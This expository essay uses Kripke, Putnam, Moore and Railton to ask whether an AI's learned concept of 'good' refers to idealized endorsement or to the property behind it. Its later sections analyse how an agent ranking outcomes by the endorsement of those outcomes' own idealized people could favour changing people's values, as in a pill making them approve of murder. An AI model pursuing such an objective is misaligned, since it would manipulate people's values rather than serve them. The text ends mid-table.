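# What a network's concept of goodness refers to: idealized endorsement or the property behind it

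## How a description can fix what a word refers to

A language model trained on human writing learns to sort the outcomes people call good from the ones they call bad. Suppose it does this with a single internal representation that corresponds roughly to the English word "good" and is strongly active for a child's recovery from an illness and weakly active for a betrayal. Two accounts of what the representation stands for fit this behavior. It may stand for idealized endorsement, meaning what people would want or approve of if they had full information and reasoned without error. Or it may stand for the property that those idealized people would be responding to when they approved, perhaps some fact about human needs that would stay the same even if people's responses to it changed.

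As long as idealized people approve of exactly the things that have the property, nobody can tell these accounts apart by looking at which outcomes the network scores highly. The accounts diverge if people change so much that even their fully informed selves would approve of something else. Philosophers of language developed most of the tools for this problem around 1970, using words such as "Neptune" and "water". Some ethical naturalists, who hold that goodness is a property that science can study, then applied them to "good".

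### Sense and referent

The referent of a word is the thing or property it stands for. Two expressions can have the same referent and still differ in another way. "Evening star" and "morning star" both refer to Venus, but a person can understand both without knowing this. In *Sense and Reference*, the German logician Frege called what differs the "sense" of an expression, and said that it contains the way the expression presents its referent. In his geometrical example, three lines a, b and c all cross at one point, which a person can describe as the place where a meets b or the place where b meets c. The two descriptions present the point differently, and learning that they refer to the same point is informative.

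Frege and Bertrand Russell thought that a proper name means the same as some description and refers to whatever fits it. Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, illustrates this with Thales. If "Thales" means "the Greek philosopher who held that all is water", then the name refers to whoever held that, and it is necessarily true that Thales held it. But surely he could have died in infancy, before he held any views.

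### Giving a meaning and fixing a referent

In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from January 1970, Kripke accused Frege of using "sense" for both the meaning of an expression and the way its referent is determined. A description can be a synonym for a word, or someone can use it to fix the word's reference, which means picking out what the word stands for without giving its meaning.

The name "Neptune" is the standard example. The astronomer Leverrier found unexplained disturbances in the orbit of Uranus and supposed that an unseen planet was causing them. According to *Descriptively Introduced Names*, he then stipulated that "Neptune" was to refer to that planet. Kripke tells the story with an "if", but his point doesn't depend on whether it is true. Suppose something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, and another body had disturbed Uranus instead. If "Neptune"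 meant "the planet that disturbs the orbit of Uranus", the other body would have been Neptune. If the description only fixed the referent, Neptune would still have been the planet that was knocked off course. Kripke holds that we use the name in this second way, so Leverrier could say without contradiction that Neptune might never have affected Uranus.

Someone who uses a description to fix what a word refers to can know without investigation that the referent, if there is one, fits the description, even when this is not a necessary truth. Kripke's example is the meter. Suppose someone stipulates that one meter is the length of a certain stick at a certain time. That person knows without measuring that the stick was one meter long at that time, but it could have been otherwise, because the stick would have been longer if someone had heated it. Similarly, Leverrier could know in advance that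 if a planet was causing the disturbances, it was Neptune. Someone who fixed the referent of "good" by idealized endorsement would likewise find it obvious that good things are the ones idealized people endorse. This would be obvious only because of how they had set up the word, so it would not be evidence that being good consists in being endorsed.

Kripke calls an expression that works like "Neptune" a rigid designator, meaning that it stands for the same thing whichever possible situation we are discussing. "The President of the United States in 1970" is not rigid. It picks out Nixon, but Hubert Humphrey might have won the election, and in that situation the phrase picks out Humphrey. "Nixon" is rigid, since nobody else could have been Nixon. Rigidity concerns how we use the word when we describe other situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* points out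 that it makes no difference if the inhabitants of those situations use different names.

Imagining other situations does not always help us tell whether a word is short for a description. Kripke thinks that "π" names a number and is not short for "the ratio of the circumference of a circle to its diameter". But that ratio could not have been different, so there is no possible situation in which the name and the description refer to different numbers, and he admits he has only a vague intuition to support his view. The same would hold for goodness if fully informed people could not have endorsed anything other than what is good.

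He also thinks that descriptions fix the referents of rather few names. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt actually did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. Kripke says that when those people say "Gödel", they are still talking about Gödel, not Schmidt, and are wrong about what he did. On his view, most speakers refer to a person through a chain of communication that leads back to whoever first gave the name. So even a description that everyone associates with "good" might neither give the word's meaning nor fix its referent.

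### Twin Earth and discovered identities

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar case for the names of substances. In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), he describes Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes and seas has a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ, but at normal temperatures and pressures nobody could distinguish it from water. The inhabitants call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word meant the same on both planets. Putnam says that once they had analyzed the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth the word "water" means XYZ.

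He then moves the story back to 1750, before anyone on either planet knew enough chemistry to find this out. Two speakers, Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth, have all the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam holds that Oscar₁'s word still applied to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ. If so, a speaker's psychological state does not by itself settle what the speaker's words apply to. Putnam's longer treatment, *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), makes this point in the famous phrase "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

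Part of what settles it is other people. Putnam confesses that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are the same, yet his word "elm" refers to elms, because others in his community can tell the difference. He calls this the division of linguistic labor. The other part is the world itself. A speaker points at a glass and says "this is water", and the word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. It may take any amount of scientific work to find out what is the same liquid as what. Putnam distinguishes two ways of extending such a definition to other possible worlds, that is, to other ways things could have been:

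- **World-relative:** for every world W and everything x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the sample in W.
- **Actual-world:** for every world W and everything x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the sample in the actual world.

In a world where the glass contains XYZ, XYZ is water under the world-relative rule but not under the actual-world rule. Putnam argues that speakers intend the actual-world rule, which makes "water" a rigid designator.

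"Water is H₂O" is a synthetic identity, a true identity that does not follow from the meanings of the words and so had to be discovered. Kripke argued that such an identity is still necessary. Everything is necessarily identical with itself, and if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. Since x is necessarily identical with x, y is also necessarily identical with x. An identity statement that links two rigid designators for the same thing is therefore true in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Water" and "H₂O" both rigidly designate the same substance, so water could not have been anything else.

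A world whose lakes are full of XYZ has no water in its lakes. Later in *Naming and Necessity* Kripke calls such a liquid "fool's water", by analogy with fool's gold. Putnam grants that it is conceivable that water is not H₂O, in the sense that people could have had experiences that made it reasonable to believe this, but he denies that it is possible.

Kripke's example of light is closer to the case of goodness, because the description mentions an effect on us. We identify light as whatever in the world affects our eyes in a certain way, but light would still have existed if everyone had been blind. If sound waves had given some creature the visual impressions that we have, the creature would have been sensitive to sound in the way we are sensitive to light, and sound would still not have been light. If the approval of fully informed people played the role that the effect on our eyes plays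 for light, goodness would be whatever in fact draws that approval, and things could still be good in a situation where nobody, however well informed, approved of them.

In *Externalism without Essentialism*, McDowell disputes Putnam's verdict that the liquid on Twin Earth is not water. He recounts that by 1980 Putnam had given up the claim that water is H₂O in all possible worlds, and thought we would apply the word to a similar substance made of H₂₀O₁₀ molecules in some other world. Putnam still kept his verdict on Twin Earth, but McDowell thinks he was not entitled to it. Chemists classify liquids by their molecular structure because the structure explains how they behave. If a liquid with a different structure behaved exactly like water, present chemistry would be badly wrong, and chemists would lose their reason for classifying by structure. This is a good reason not to require every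 theory to accept the verdict on Twin Earth. The difference between giving a meaning and fixing a referent doesn't depend on that verdict, because the example of the planet Neptune is enough to show it.

### Moore's open question

Decades before Kripke and Putnam, the English philosopher G. E. Moore argued that goodness cannot be defined. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he tests the proposal that "good" means "something we desire to desire". If it did, then asking whether it is good to desire to desire A would be asking whether the desire to desire A is itself one of the things we desire to desire. Moore replies that we have nothing so complicated in mind. He adds that we understand perfectly well what it means to doubt that the things we desire to desire are good. He allows that they may in fact always be good, but concludes that being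 good and being something we desire to desire are different notions.

This is the open question argument, and it applies to other definitions in the same way. If "good" meant "pleasant", a person who called something pleasant but not good would be contradicting himself, and he does not seem to be. The argument also applies to idealized endorsement, which is similar to Moore's own example but more refined. Someone can ask "Fully informed people would approve of it, but is it good?" without misunderstanding any of the words.

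Moore went further and concluded that goodness is distinct from every natural property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) sets out the objection that became influential from the 1970s on. Moore tended not to distinguish concepts from properties. His argument may show that the concept of good differs from the concept of pleasant, but it does not follow that they are concepts of different properties. A person who knows no chemistry can sensibly wonder whether H₂O is water, even though it is. The naturalist Richard Boyd built on this objection. As Geirsson explains his view, "good" has a synthetic definition, as "water" does, meaning that some phrase names the natural property that goodness is without being a synonym for "good".

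The reply leaves two positions open on idealized endorsement. A naturalist may hold that goodness is the property of being endorsed by idealized people, and that this identity is a discovery. Or the naturalist may use the description "what idealized people would endorse" only to fix what "goodness" refers to, and identify goodness with the property that explains the endorsement. Peter Railton's account of a person's good could support either position, since it appeals both to what an idealized self would want and to the facts that explain that want.

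Several philosophers reply that goodness does not work like water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Derek Parfit argues that the idea of water has a gap in it, because to be water is to have whatever property explains the behavior of the stuff in lakes and rivers, and being H₂O fills the gap. He says the idea of goodness has no such gap, because to be good is just to be good. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argue from Moral Twin Earth, an imagined planet where a different property guides the use of moral words but whose people still seem to disagree with us about what is good. Richard Chappell's blog post *Against Synthetic Ethical Naturalism* (2006) objects to the rigidity. Chappell argues that if something in another world plays the role by which we pick out goodness, it is good there, whatever its underlying nature, and that morality should not depend on which property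 happens to play the role in our world.

These objections count against the proposal that "good" works like "water", but they do not repair Moore's step from concepts to properties, which remains invalid as a general form of argument. Parfit's objection also assumes that the idea of goodness has no gap to fill, which a defender of the reference-fixing reading would deny. On that reading, the gap is filled by whatever idealized people would be responding to. The defender still has to explain why anyone should believe the word works this way. Chappell, following Michael Smith, similarly argues that a naturalist must be able to say what the good-making role is before saying which property plays it, and that no experiment will establish what the role is. Philosophers disagree about how much of Moore's argument survives.

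### Learned concepts

A learned concept is an internal representation that a network forms in training and uses to classify, predict or choose. An AI whose objective is defined over a learned concept ranks outcomes by how well the concept applies to them and acts to bring about the highest-ranked ones. If the concept is the network's counterpart of "good", the ranking may follow idealized endorsement or the property behind it, depending on which one the concept refers to.

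## Railton's account: idealized wants and the facts behind them

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, uses both idealized endorsement and the facts behind it in his account, and he takes a position on which explains the other. He wanted to show that facts about value could belong to an ordinary empirical theory of human beings. He thinks that anyone who postulates such facts must show that they meet two conditions. The first, independence, is that the facts are as they are whether or not people believe in them or have good reason to. The second, feedback, is that people can interact with the facts in a way that influences what they perceive, think and do. He applies these conditions first to what is good for a particular person, which he calls non-moral goodness, and then to moral rightness.

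### From wants to interests

Railton calls a person's wants, conscious or unconscious, his subjective interests. He compares them to tastes. Just as finding sugar sweet means getting a certain sensation from it in ordinary circumstances, taking a subjective interest in something means having a positive attitude or inclination toward it in such circumstances. In both cases, facts about the person, the object and the surroundings explain why this sort of object produces this response in this person. Railton calls these facts the reduction basis of the response.

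Wants are a poor guide to what is good for someone, since people often want things out of ignorance or confusion and later wish they had never sought them. So Railton imagines that an actual person, A, becomes A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination. A+ fully knows A's body, mind, circumstances and history, as well as the relevant laws of nature, and makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends.

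A+ considers what he would want himself to want if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances, which may be quite different from what he wants for himself. For example, A+ presumably doesn't want more information, because he already has all of it, but he might want himself to want more knowledge if he were back in A's place. Railton calls the wants that A+ picks out for A "objectified subjective interests".

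Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels miserable while traveling in a foreign country. He craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar and he wants to settle his stomach. His idealized self, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is homesick but also that he is dehydrated, a condition travelers often cannot detect from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Plenty of clear fluids would quickly improve his condition and even help with the homesickness, though Lonnie-Plus also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus might wish that he would want clear fluids rather than milk if he were in Lonnie's place.

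### Which explains which

Lonnie-Plus's wish has a reduction basis, just as Lonnie's craving does. This basis consists of the facts about Lonnie and his circumstances that Lonnie-Plus would combine with his general knowledge to reach his view. These include Lonnie's present tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, what will happen if he stays dehydrated, and the effects and availability of various drinks.

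Railton holds that this basis, rather than the fact that Lonnie-Plus would have certain wants, makes it true that clear fluids are in Lonnie's interest. The facts in the basis give Lonnie what Railton calls an objective interest in clear fluids, and that interest explains why Lonnie-Plus would want what he does. On this account, something is good for a person if and only if it would satisfy one of the person's objective interests.

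In a footnote, Railton compares this with probability. A person might have any degree of belief that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate, but only one degree would be rational for someone who knew the laws of physics and the initial conditions. Railton supposes that it is one fifth. Physical facts about the sample, together with the laws of quantum mechanics, ground that judgment and also make the objective probability one fifth. The objective probability can then explain why an ideal forecaster would settle on one fifth, but the forecaster's judgment cannot explain the probability, because that depends on the laws of physics.

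| | The uranium sample | Lonnie |
|---|---|---|
| Actual attitude | Whatever degree of belief the person has | A craving for milk |
| Attitude with ideal information | A degree of belief of one fifth | A wish that, in Lonnie's place, he would want clear fluids |
| What explains the ideal attitude | The state of the sample and the laws of physics | Lonnie's dehydration, his tastes and the effects of different drinks |

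The comparison has a limit. A physicist can calculate the probability of decay without mentioning a forecaster, but nobody has comparable laws for working out from facts about Lonnie's body and tastes that clear fluids are in his interest. Railton picks out the relevant facts as the ones A+ would use, so we still need the idealized self to identify an interest, even if its wishes do not make anything an interest. The idealized self therefore serves as a reference-fixing description, as in the case of Neptune.

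In another footnote, Railton suggests how one might do without the idealized self. If we had a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, we could apply it directly to facts about A, which would remove "any essential reference to the imaginary individual A+". Elsewhere, though, he says a person's good consists, roughly, in "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing". That sounds like idealized endorsement, and many readers have understood him that way. His explicit claim about what makes an interest exist is a better guide to his view, since he offers this phrase only as a rough summary.

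### Three things "good for Lonnie" could stand for

In this example, "good for Lonnie" could refer to three things. It might refer to the property of being something Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want. It might refer to the facts that explain this wish, such as how a drink would affect a dehydrated person with Lonnie's tastes. Or it might refer to the clear fluids themselves.

The fluids are the easiest candidate to rule out. If Lonnie felt ill because he had drunk far too much water, more of it would be bad for him, and Lonnie-Plus would not recommend it. Someone whose concept of Lonnie's good was a concept of clear fluids would get this case wrong. The fluids are good for Lonnie in his present state, but they are not what being good for him consists in. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* explains, Moore had already seen that "x is good if and only if x is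 N" can be a claim about which things are good or a claim about what goodness is.

The endorsement is harder to separate from the facts behind it, but one way is to keep the endorsement the same and vary the facts. Suppose another traveler also needs clear fluids, but only because he has eaten something very salty. His idealized self would want the same thing for him as Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie, for a somewhat different reason. The two cases have an obvious property in common if "good for" refers to idealized endorsement. If it refers to the explanatory facts instead, we have to say what those facts have in common, which gets harder as we add cases such as friendship, interesting work and sleep.

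We can also try to vary the endorsement while keeping the facts the same. Whether this is possible depends on what the reduction basis includes. If it includes only facts about dehydration and its remedies, we can imagine a psychologically different Lonnie whose informed self would prefer that he stay ill, although the facts about his body are unchanged. But if the basis also includes everything in Lonnie's makeup that determines what he would want when fully informed, the endorsement cannot change unless the basis does.

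Railton's own list suggests the wider basis, because it includes Lonnie's constitution, his tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. If the basis is this wide, a change in people's deepest dispositions would change both the endorsement and the facts behind it. That leaves open whether what is good would change too or stay tied to the dispositions people actually have.

### How interests shape wants

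Railton's feedback condition requires that facts about a person's good have some influence on the person. He describes a process he calls the wants/interests mechanism. Suppose Lonnie gives in to his craving and drinks the milk. Soon he feels much worse. Still longing for something familiar, he notices a sign for 7-Up and drinks two bottles. Within a few hours his mood starts to improve. He buys more, and the next morning he feels much better.

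The next time Lonnie is ill abroad, he may look for 7-Up, perhaps without knowing why, and settle for a local lime soda or mineral water if he can't find it. After several such trips, he actually wants clear drinks when he feels this way and has an aversion to milk. He has learned something about his own good without learning that he was dehydrated.

Railton adds a second traveler, Tad, to show that interests can explain something other than hypothetical wants. Tad is in the same condition as Lonnie but wants clear fluids from the start, and he recovers while Lonnie remains listless. Both men acted on their wants, but they fared differently because Tad's wants fitted his interests better. Their beliefs about their interests would not explain this, since Lonnie would still have felt worse even if he had been entirely convinced that milk was good for him.

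Railton gives a broadly evolutionary reason to expect such a mechanism. Wants guide human behavior more than instincts do, and humans would not have survived for long if experience did nothing to bring their wants closer to their basic needs. He does not think the mechanism is reliable. A person's wants can differ from his interests by any amount, and many people live normal lives without recognizing some of their most important interests. Culture lets people learn from the experience of others, but it can also teach them to want things that are bad for them. Railton expects the mechanism to work best in areas where trial and error works well and people are much alike, so he also expects more agreement there about what is good. He says he is in no position to say whether these predictions are correct.

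In this story, the only causes are the dehydration, the drinks and the relief. Lonnie-Plus does not exist, so he cannot influence anyone. If the word "good" refers to whatever has helped shape people's wants over time, this is a reason to think it refers to the facts behind the endorsement rather than the endorsement itself. But the argument depends on that assumption about reference. People also think about their good by imagining better-informed versions of themselves, as when they say "if I'd known, I wouldn't have wanted it", and a word could get its reference from that practice.

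### Moral rightness

So far the account concerns only what is good for one person. For Railton, moral evaluation mainly concerns conduct that affects several people, and it does not always let the interests of the strongest prevail. He therefore links moral rightness to what he calls the social point of view, which is impartial and counts equally the interests of everyone an action might affect. Something is morally right to the degree that it approaches what people would rationally approve from this point of view if they had full and vivid information.

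These interests are objective because the standard assumes full information. Railton equates the standard with what it is rational to do, from the social point of view, to bring about what is intrinsically good for people. Something is intrinsically good for a person if it is in his objective interest apart from any other interest it serves.

This requires comparing different people's interests. Railton assumes that fully informed people would give fairly definite and similar answers if they asked themselves whether it would matter more to have one interest satisfied as person A or another satisfied as person B. He does not assume that all these comparisons come down to a single good such as happiness. He also accepts that a rational person may have no reason of his own to do what is morally right.

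Idealization now enters twice, in identifying each person's interests and in the impartial approval, so the choice between endorsement and the facts behind it arises again. Sinclair (2006), in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, points out that Railton's standard specifies when something is right but not which property rightness is. Rightness could be the disposition to win the approval of rational, fully informed and impartial people, or it could be the ground of that disposition, which is whatever about the actions would lead such people to approve of them. Sinclair notes that if it is the ground, nothing guarantees in advance that right actions have anything in common except that they would win this approval.

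Sinclair argues that both options are a problem for Railton, who wants moral properties to have their own role in good empirical explanations. If rightness is the disposition, then highly idealized circumstances that never occur would have to affect the real world, which Sinclair finds implausible. If rightness is the ground, he thinks Railton has given no reason to expect that scientists will need the concept of rightness, since they could cite the particular features of each case.

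Railton's main example of such an explanation is social unrest. A society that ignores the interests of some group creates a potential for discontent, even if everyone believes the society is just. When the group gains the means to organize, its pressure may shift the society's norms toward giving the group's interests more weight. He cites rebellions against feudal estates and movements for the vote, religious freedom and collective bargaining. He also points out that plantation slavery in the New World appeared late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. He describes his historical account as sketchy and one-sided.

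Sinclair's objection is stronger here than it would be in Lonnie's case. A historian can explain a revolt by a group's hunger and exclusion without deciding what an impartial, fully informed judge would approve of. Railton's best reply is his comparison with chemistry. Physicists can explain an element's valence, its capacity to combine with other elements, by the structure of its atoms, but chemists still need the notion of valence to state general laws. Railton acknowledges that this comparison could support him only if there were a comparable theory of interests. Sinclair suggests that Railton could keep his account of rightness if he stopped requiring rightness to explain events other than people's moral judgments.

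### Reforming definitions

Railton calls his accounts of goodness and rightness "reforming naturalistic definitions". A reforming definition proposes a way to use a word and need not match exactly what speakers already mean by it. Railton grants that someone can understand his definition and still ask whether a thing that fits it is good, as Moore's open question argument predicts. He replies that no argument can close such questions, because definitions cannot be proved or disproved, but that some open questions should disturb us less than others.

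Railton judges a definition of "good" partly by whether people can still use the word to evaluate things. They should recognize the defined notion as one of goodness, and it should have a plausible connection with what would motivate them on careful reflection. He also considers whether the word, so defined, is useful in explanatory theories supported by evidence. He expects readers who find his empirical suggestions entirely unconvincing to find his definitions unconvincing too.

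In *Naturalism and Prescriptivity*, Railton (1989) describes his naturalism as a method and leaves it to inquiry to determine which properties are natural. He refers readers to the philosopher Richard Brandt for the idea of reforming definitions, and he considers the complaint that a reform can go so far that it changes the subject. Hedonists, for example, identify a person's good with happiness. A critic might say that in ordinary talk a good thing is something reason commands us to pursue, and that a hedonist who drops this idea is no longer talking about a person's good. Railton thinks the hedonist can reply that he is not convinced the idea is central to ordinary talk, and that the critic needs to give more support for it.

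A reforming definition differs from a discovered identity. Water was H₂O before any chemist proposed to define it that way, whereas a proposal to use "good for him" for what satisfies a person's objective interests could be worth adopting even if the phrase had previously stood for something else, or for nothing definite. Sinclair nevertheless reads Railton's definitions as synthetic claims about the properties that moral words already refer to, which we should assess by the evidence. This reading fits Railton's 1986 statement that moral properties may be reducible to natural ones. It also fits a 2019 blog post, *Metaethics 0008*, which reports that Railton answers Moore in his 1989 paper with the comparison between water and H₂O.

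Railton is committed to the possibility of a synthetic identity, and he offers his definitions as something like hypotheses about such an identity. He does not claim to have shown that ordinary speakers were already referring to objective interests. A reader who accepts the identity still has to decide whether it involves idealized endorsement or the reduction basis.

### Objections to the idealized self

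Connie Rosati published two well-known objections to accounts of this kind in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). One is that the idealized self lacks authority over the actual one. Norlin's (1995) review illustrates this with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her idealized self has to empathize with her friends to fully grasp how this makes them feel. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care what this more sensitive self wants for her. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Norlin compares the woman to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order a chocolate pie.

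Railton's A+ would not make that mistake about the pie, because he has to consider what he would want in A's actual condition. If A hates chocolate and always will, A+ would not recommend it. Empathy is a harder case, because it may change what A+ cares about when he advises A, as well as what he knows about A's tastes.

Railton says that a person who became vividly convinced that full reflection did not support one of his desires would presumably feel that this counted against acting on it. He does not claim that reason or logic obliges people to follow their idealized selves. Norlin, too, treats it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what an idealized adviser wanted. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by counting a person's ideals as part of her motivational system. Someone who lacks empathy but wants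 more of it then has a reason of her own to listen to an empathetic adviser. The reply does not help with a person who has no such ideal.

A similar worry appears in a recent argument about things that are good for a person in themselves. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, although there is only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose that listening to music is intrinsically good for David. Zhuang asks how we could tell that his idealized self would want him to go, and argues that every answer fails:

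- If we cannot tell, the account depends on personal desires that it leaves unexplained, and it may be circular.
- If we infer it from David's present desires, his good depends on his state of mind and is not objective.
- If we infer it from the desires he would have with full information, these give him no reason to go now, since he may at present have no feeling for music at all.

The first two points assume Railton promised more than he did. There can be facts about David's constitution that no observer can discover. The independence condition requires only that a person's interests not depend on what anyone thinks they are, so they can still depend on his psychology. Railton says that our past choices affect our interests as they affect our weight or income, through their actual results. Zhuang also uses "objective interests" for the desires that an idealized self would want a person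 to have, but Railton distinguishes those desires from objective interests. The third point does have some force, for the same reason that Rosati's objection does.

Rosati's other objection is that a fully informed self may be impossible. People can choose between licorice and peach ice cream without changing their tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined insensitivity means developing some capacities and stifling others. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain kind of person. A fully informed self that could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that it would have no settled personality with which to prefer either.

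Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options, so an account that required her to know only what she is capable of knowing might avoid them. This weaker standard is enough for Lonnie, who needs to know about dehydration but not what it is like to live every life open to him. However, it makes the endorsement depend on how much a particular person can know.

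Even if A+ is possible, the description of A+ may not settle what he would want. Railton is not troubled if A+ finds several options equally appealing, because then they are equally good for A. He is more concerned that there might be no definite answer at all, and he suggests two ways there could be one. First, we often know how a small change in belief would affect someone's desires. Lonnie, for example, would no longer want to act on his craving for milk if he learned what it would do to him. If the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which Railton admits is a big "if", we might work out what A+ would want through many such changes. Second, people who differ greatly in their desires tend to differ in their beliefs, so beliefs and desires appear to vary together. If the description of A+ settles everything he believes, which Railton calls another big "if", it may come close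 to settling his desires as well.

Both suggestions are doubtful. A woman who spends her twenties in a convent and then studies economics may well end up with different ideals from a woman who did the same things in the opposite order. People also tend to learn about whatever already interests them, so beliefs and desires may be linked partly because desires influence beliefs.

If different routes to full information produce different idealized selves, we need a way to select the right one. We could choose the route that the person would approve of on reflection, but her answer may depend on how she reflects, which raises the same problem again. Nor can we rely on the idealized self's approval of the process that produced it, because a brainwashed person may be grateful for the brainwashing. A defender of the reduction basis could say that the right idealized self is the one whose advice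 matches the person's objective interests, but that would be circular unless we had some other way to identify those interests. Evidence about Lonnie's health and how he feels might be enough to identify his, but it is much less clear what evidence would show which of two careers or two religions is in a person's interests.

Railton acknowledges that idealizing a person may disturb what we are trying to measure. So much information and ability might alter A's psychology, and A+ may be unable to set aside the desires that come from his own unusual situation when he thinks about what he would want in A's place. Railton compares this with ordinary research on preferences, where asking people what they want can change what they say they want. He concludes that we need a theory of these disturbances and should be careful in attributing interests to people, but that the problem does not by itself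 justify doubting that the interests exist.

This reply works best if the reduction basis is what makes something an interest. Then Lonnie needs clear fluids whatever Lonnie-Plus wants, and a Lonnie-Plus distorted by idealization would be a bad source of evidence about what Lonnie needs. If the endorsement made the fluids good for Lonnie, there would be no separate fact for Lonnie-Plus to be wrong about. Someone who held that view would have to say in advance which changes to Lonnie count as distortions, without checking the results against what is good for him.

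## Three ways to read "what idealized people would endorse"

Lonnie-Plus advises one traveler, whose tastes and circumstances are already given. An agent that ranks whole outcomes has to compare some outcomes in which people have different tastes and dispositions, which makes "what idealized people would endorse" ambiguous. It might refer to idealized versions of the people who would live in the outcome or of the people who actually exist. The agent might also ignore endorsement and rank outcomes by whatever property the endorsement responds to.

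An outcome here is a complete way things could turn out, so it is itself a possible world, usually with people in it. Let E_v(x) be how far the idealized people of world v endorse outcome x. Let @ be the actual world, and let F be the property that in fact underlies endorsement in @. The phrase can then express any of these objectives:

- The flexible reading scores x by E_x(x), which is how far the idealized people of x endorse x itself.
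- The rigidified reading scores x by E_@(x), which is how far the idealized selves of actual people endorse x.
- The property reading scores x by F(x), which is how far x has the property F, whatever anyone would think of it.

### A pill that makes people approve of murder

Arbital's online encyclopedia page *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* offers a good test, an imaginary pill that makes you think it is right to secretly murder twelve-year-olds. You should not reason that the pill is good to take because the murders would be all right once you had taken it.

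Suppose that in some outcome, m, everyone has taken this pill, murder is common, and full information would not reverse the pill's effects. Then E_m(m) is high, so the flexible reading ranks m among the good outcomes. An agent with this objective could do as well by changing what people would endorse as by bringing about what they would already endorse. A defender could say that idealization ought to undo the pill's effects, as it undoes ignorance, but this would not help if people had grown up with the same dispositions without the pill, because there would be no effects to undo.

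The flexible reading has some appeal, because what is good for people often depends on what they are like. If a harmless pill made everyone love licorice, it would be good to give them licorice. The rigidified reading allows for this too, since our idealized selves can approve of giving people what they would enjoy. They can do so without counting a taste for murder as a reason in favor of murder.

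On the rigidified reading, m scores badly because the idealized selves of people who have not taken the pill do not endorse it. But if everyone really takes the pill tomorrow, m will be the actual world, and a rule based on whoever exists in the end would favor the murders. So "actual" people has to mean people as they are at the time of the judgment, or at some earlier time.

The property reading also gives m a low score. Suppose F is, roughly, the meeting of human needs. Murder leaves the victims' needs unmet, whatever the murderers think of it. Railton's reduction basis may include people's own dispositions, but F cannot include them in a way that would let the pill give m more of F. This is because F underlies what actual idealized people endorse, and they do not endorse m.

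### Uncertainty about which world is actual

Suppose that the idealized people of @ endorse each outcome exactly to the degree that it has F, and that goodness is F. Then E_@(x) = F(x) for every x, including outcomes in which people have taken strange pills. An agent that knew everything about the actual world would rank outcomes the same way on the rigidified reading as on the property reading, so nobody could tell from its choices which objective it had.

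Real agents know much less. An agent may be unsure what people would endorse with full information, because that depends on facts about their psychology that it has not discovered. Let P(v) be the probability it gives to v being the actual world. On the rigidified reading, its expected score for x is

Σ_v P(v) E_v(x).

This score is the sum, over the candidate worlds, of the endorsement x would get from each world's idealized people, weighted by the probability that the world is actual. The sum assumes that endorsement in different worlds fits on one scale. On the property reading, the score is F(x), because F is the same property whichever world is actual.

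Now suppose the agent finds evidence that someone put the pill in the water supply a century ago, and that everyone alive today has the dispositions it produces. This makes it more likely that idealized people in the actual world would approve of murder. On the rigidified reading, the expected score of an outcome full of murders therefore goes up, although the agent has learned nothing new about what murder does to anyone. On the property reading, the score stays the same, and the agent concludes that people's approval is a poor guide to what is good.

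This contrast depends on how the agent understands F. If its concept already stands for the meeting of human needs, the news about the water makes no difference. But if the agent knows F only as "whatever underlies endorsement in the actual world", it is unsure which property F is. Each candidate world v has its own underlying property, F_v. If F_v(x) = E_v(x) in every v, the agent's expected score is Σ_v P(v) F_v(x), the same sum as on the rigidified reading. So two agents whose concepts have the same referent can respond differently to the same evidence about people if one of them knows the referent only by description.

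### Two-dimensional semantics

Philosophers of language have a general framework for this kind of dependence, called two-dimensional semantics. In ordinary possible-world semantics, what an expression picks out depends on one possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* explains that the newer framework makes it depend on two. *Possible world semantics meets metaphysics* (Pelman 2024) describes this as a refinement of the older theory, which dealt with worlds considered only as counterfactual and not as actual.

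Putnam considered Twin Earth as counterfactual. He took for granted that our lakes contain H₂O, and so concluded that Twin Earth's do not contain water. To consider Twin Earth as actual, we suppose that our lakes have contained XYZ all along. In that case we would say that water had turned out to be XYZ.

A word's primary intension is what it applies to in worlds considered as actual, and its secondary intension is what it applies to in worlds considered as counterfactual. The philosopher Frank Jackson calls these the A-intension and the C-intension. The two agree about whichever world we treat as actual, as the course notes *The Secrets of A-intensions Revealed* (2006) point out, but they may disagree about other worlds.

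E_v(x) already has this structure, with v considered as actual and x as counterfactual. Let o be an outcome with ordinary people and little murder, and suppose that the people of m, having taken the pill, prefer a world with plenty of it. Their endorsements look like this:

| | Endorsement of o | Endorsement of m |
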